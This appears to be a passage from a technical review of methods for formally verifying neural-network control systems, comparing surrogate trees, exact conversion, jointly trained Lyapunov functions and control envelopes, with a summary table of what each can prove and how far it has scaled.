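If the engineer can choose the controller, the simplest option is a tree or piecewise-linear policy that performs well enough, because the proof then covers the controller that runs. If only a network performs well enough but the engineer can train it, training it together with a Lyapunov function avoids the need for a surrogate, at least for plants with up to about eight variables. The hardest case is a fixed network trained by someone else. If the plant has few state variables, exact conversion is the natural first attempt. If a proven envelope exists, checking the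 network against it gives a stronger result than a proof over a limited horizon.

Tian and colleagues object that an extracted tree is not guaranteed to be equivalent to its network, so proofs about the tree are only probably and approximately correct for the network. This criticism is fair when agreement between the two has only been checked on samples, but it does not apply when a solver has bounded the gap between them. Surrogates with a bounded gap remain useful because established tools for piecewise-linear systems can analyze them but cannot handle the original controller directly.

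*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses such a surrogate for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It fits a linear formula to the controller in each cell of the state space and treats the remaining difference as a disturbance. This makes it possible to analyse a controller that acts continuously, which step-by-step methods cannot do. A network verifier can check the size of the disturbance, but some of these checks were difficult for existing verifiers. Another network generated the camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the analysis also depends on real images resembling the generated ones.

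A surrogate can be worth extracting even without a proof that it matches the network. It may reveal an irrelevant input or produce a counterexample to test on the network, and neither use requires the tree and the network to agree everywhere.

The table compares what each approach can establish. All of them also assume that the equations match the real plant, and testing is still needed to determine how well a controller performs its task.

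| Approach | What is proved | About which controller | What still depends on data | What it has scaled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree with sampled fidelity | Stability, safety or robustness | The tree | Whether the network acts like the tree | Four variables for stability, and a 177-node quadrotor tree for safety over 30 steps |
| Surrogate with a computed gap | Properties that tolerate the gap | The network | Nothing | Networks with two layers of 50 units |
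| Exact conversion | Any property proved for the tree | The network | Nothing | Two variables with two layers of 32 units, or four variables with two layers of 8 |
| Lyapunov function trained with the controller | Convergence to the target or a small set around it | The network | Nothing | Six variables, or eight with estimation errors |
| Control envelope | Safety for unlimited time | The network | Nothing | Car following and aircraft collision avoidance |
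| Tree that runs the plant | Stability, safety or robustness | The tree in use | Nothing | The same sizes as for a surrogate tree |
| Piecewise-linear policy | Limits on the reachable states over a fixed number of steps | The policy in use | Nothing | Twelve variables |
| Safe controller stored as a tree | Whatever held for the original controller | The tree in use | Nothing | Ten rooms and 52,488 state-action pairs |
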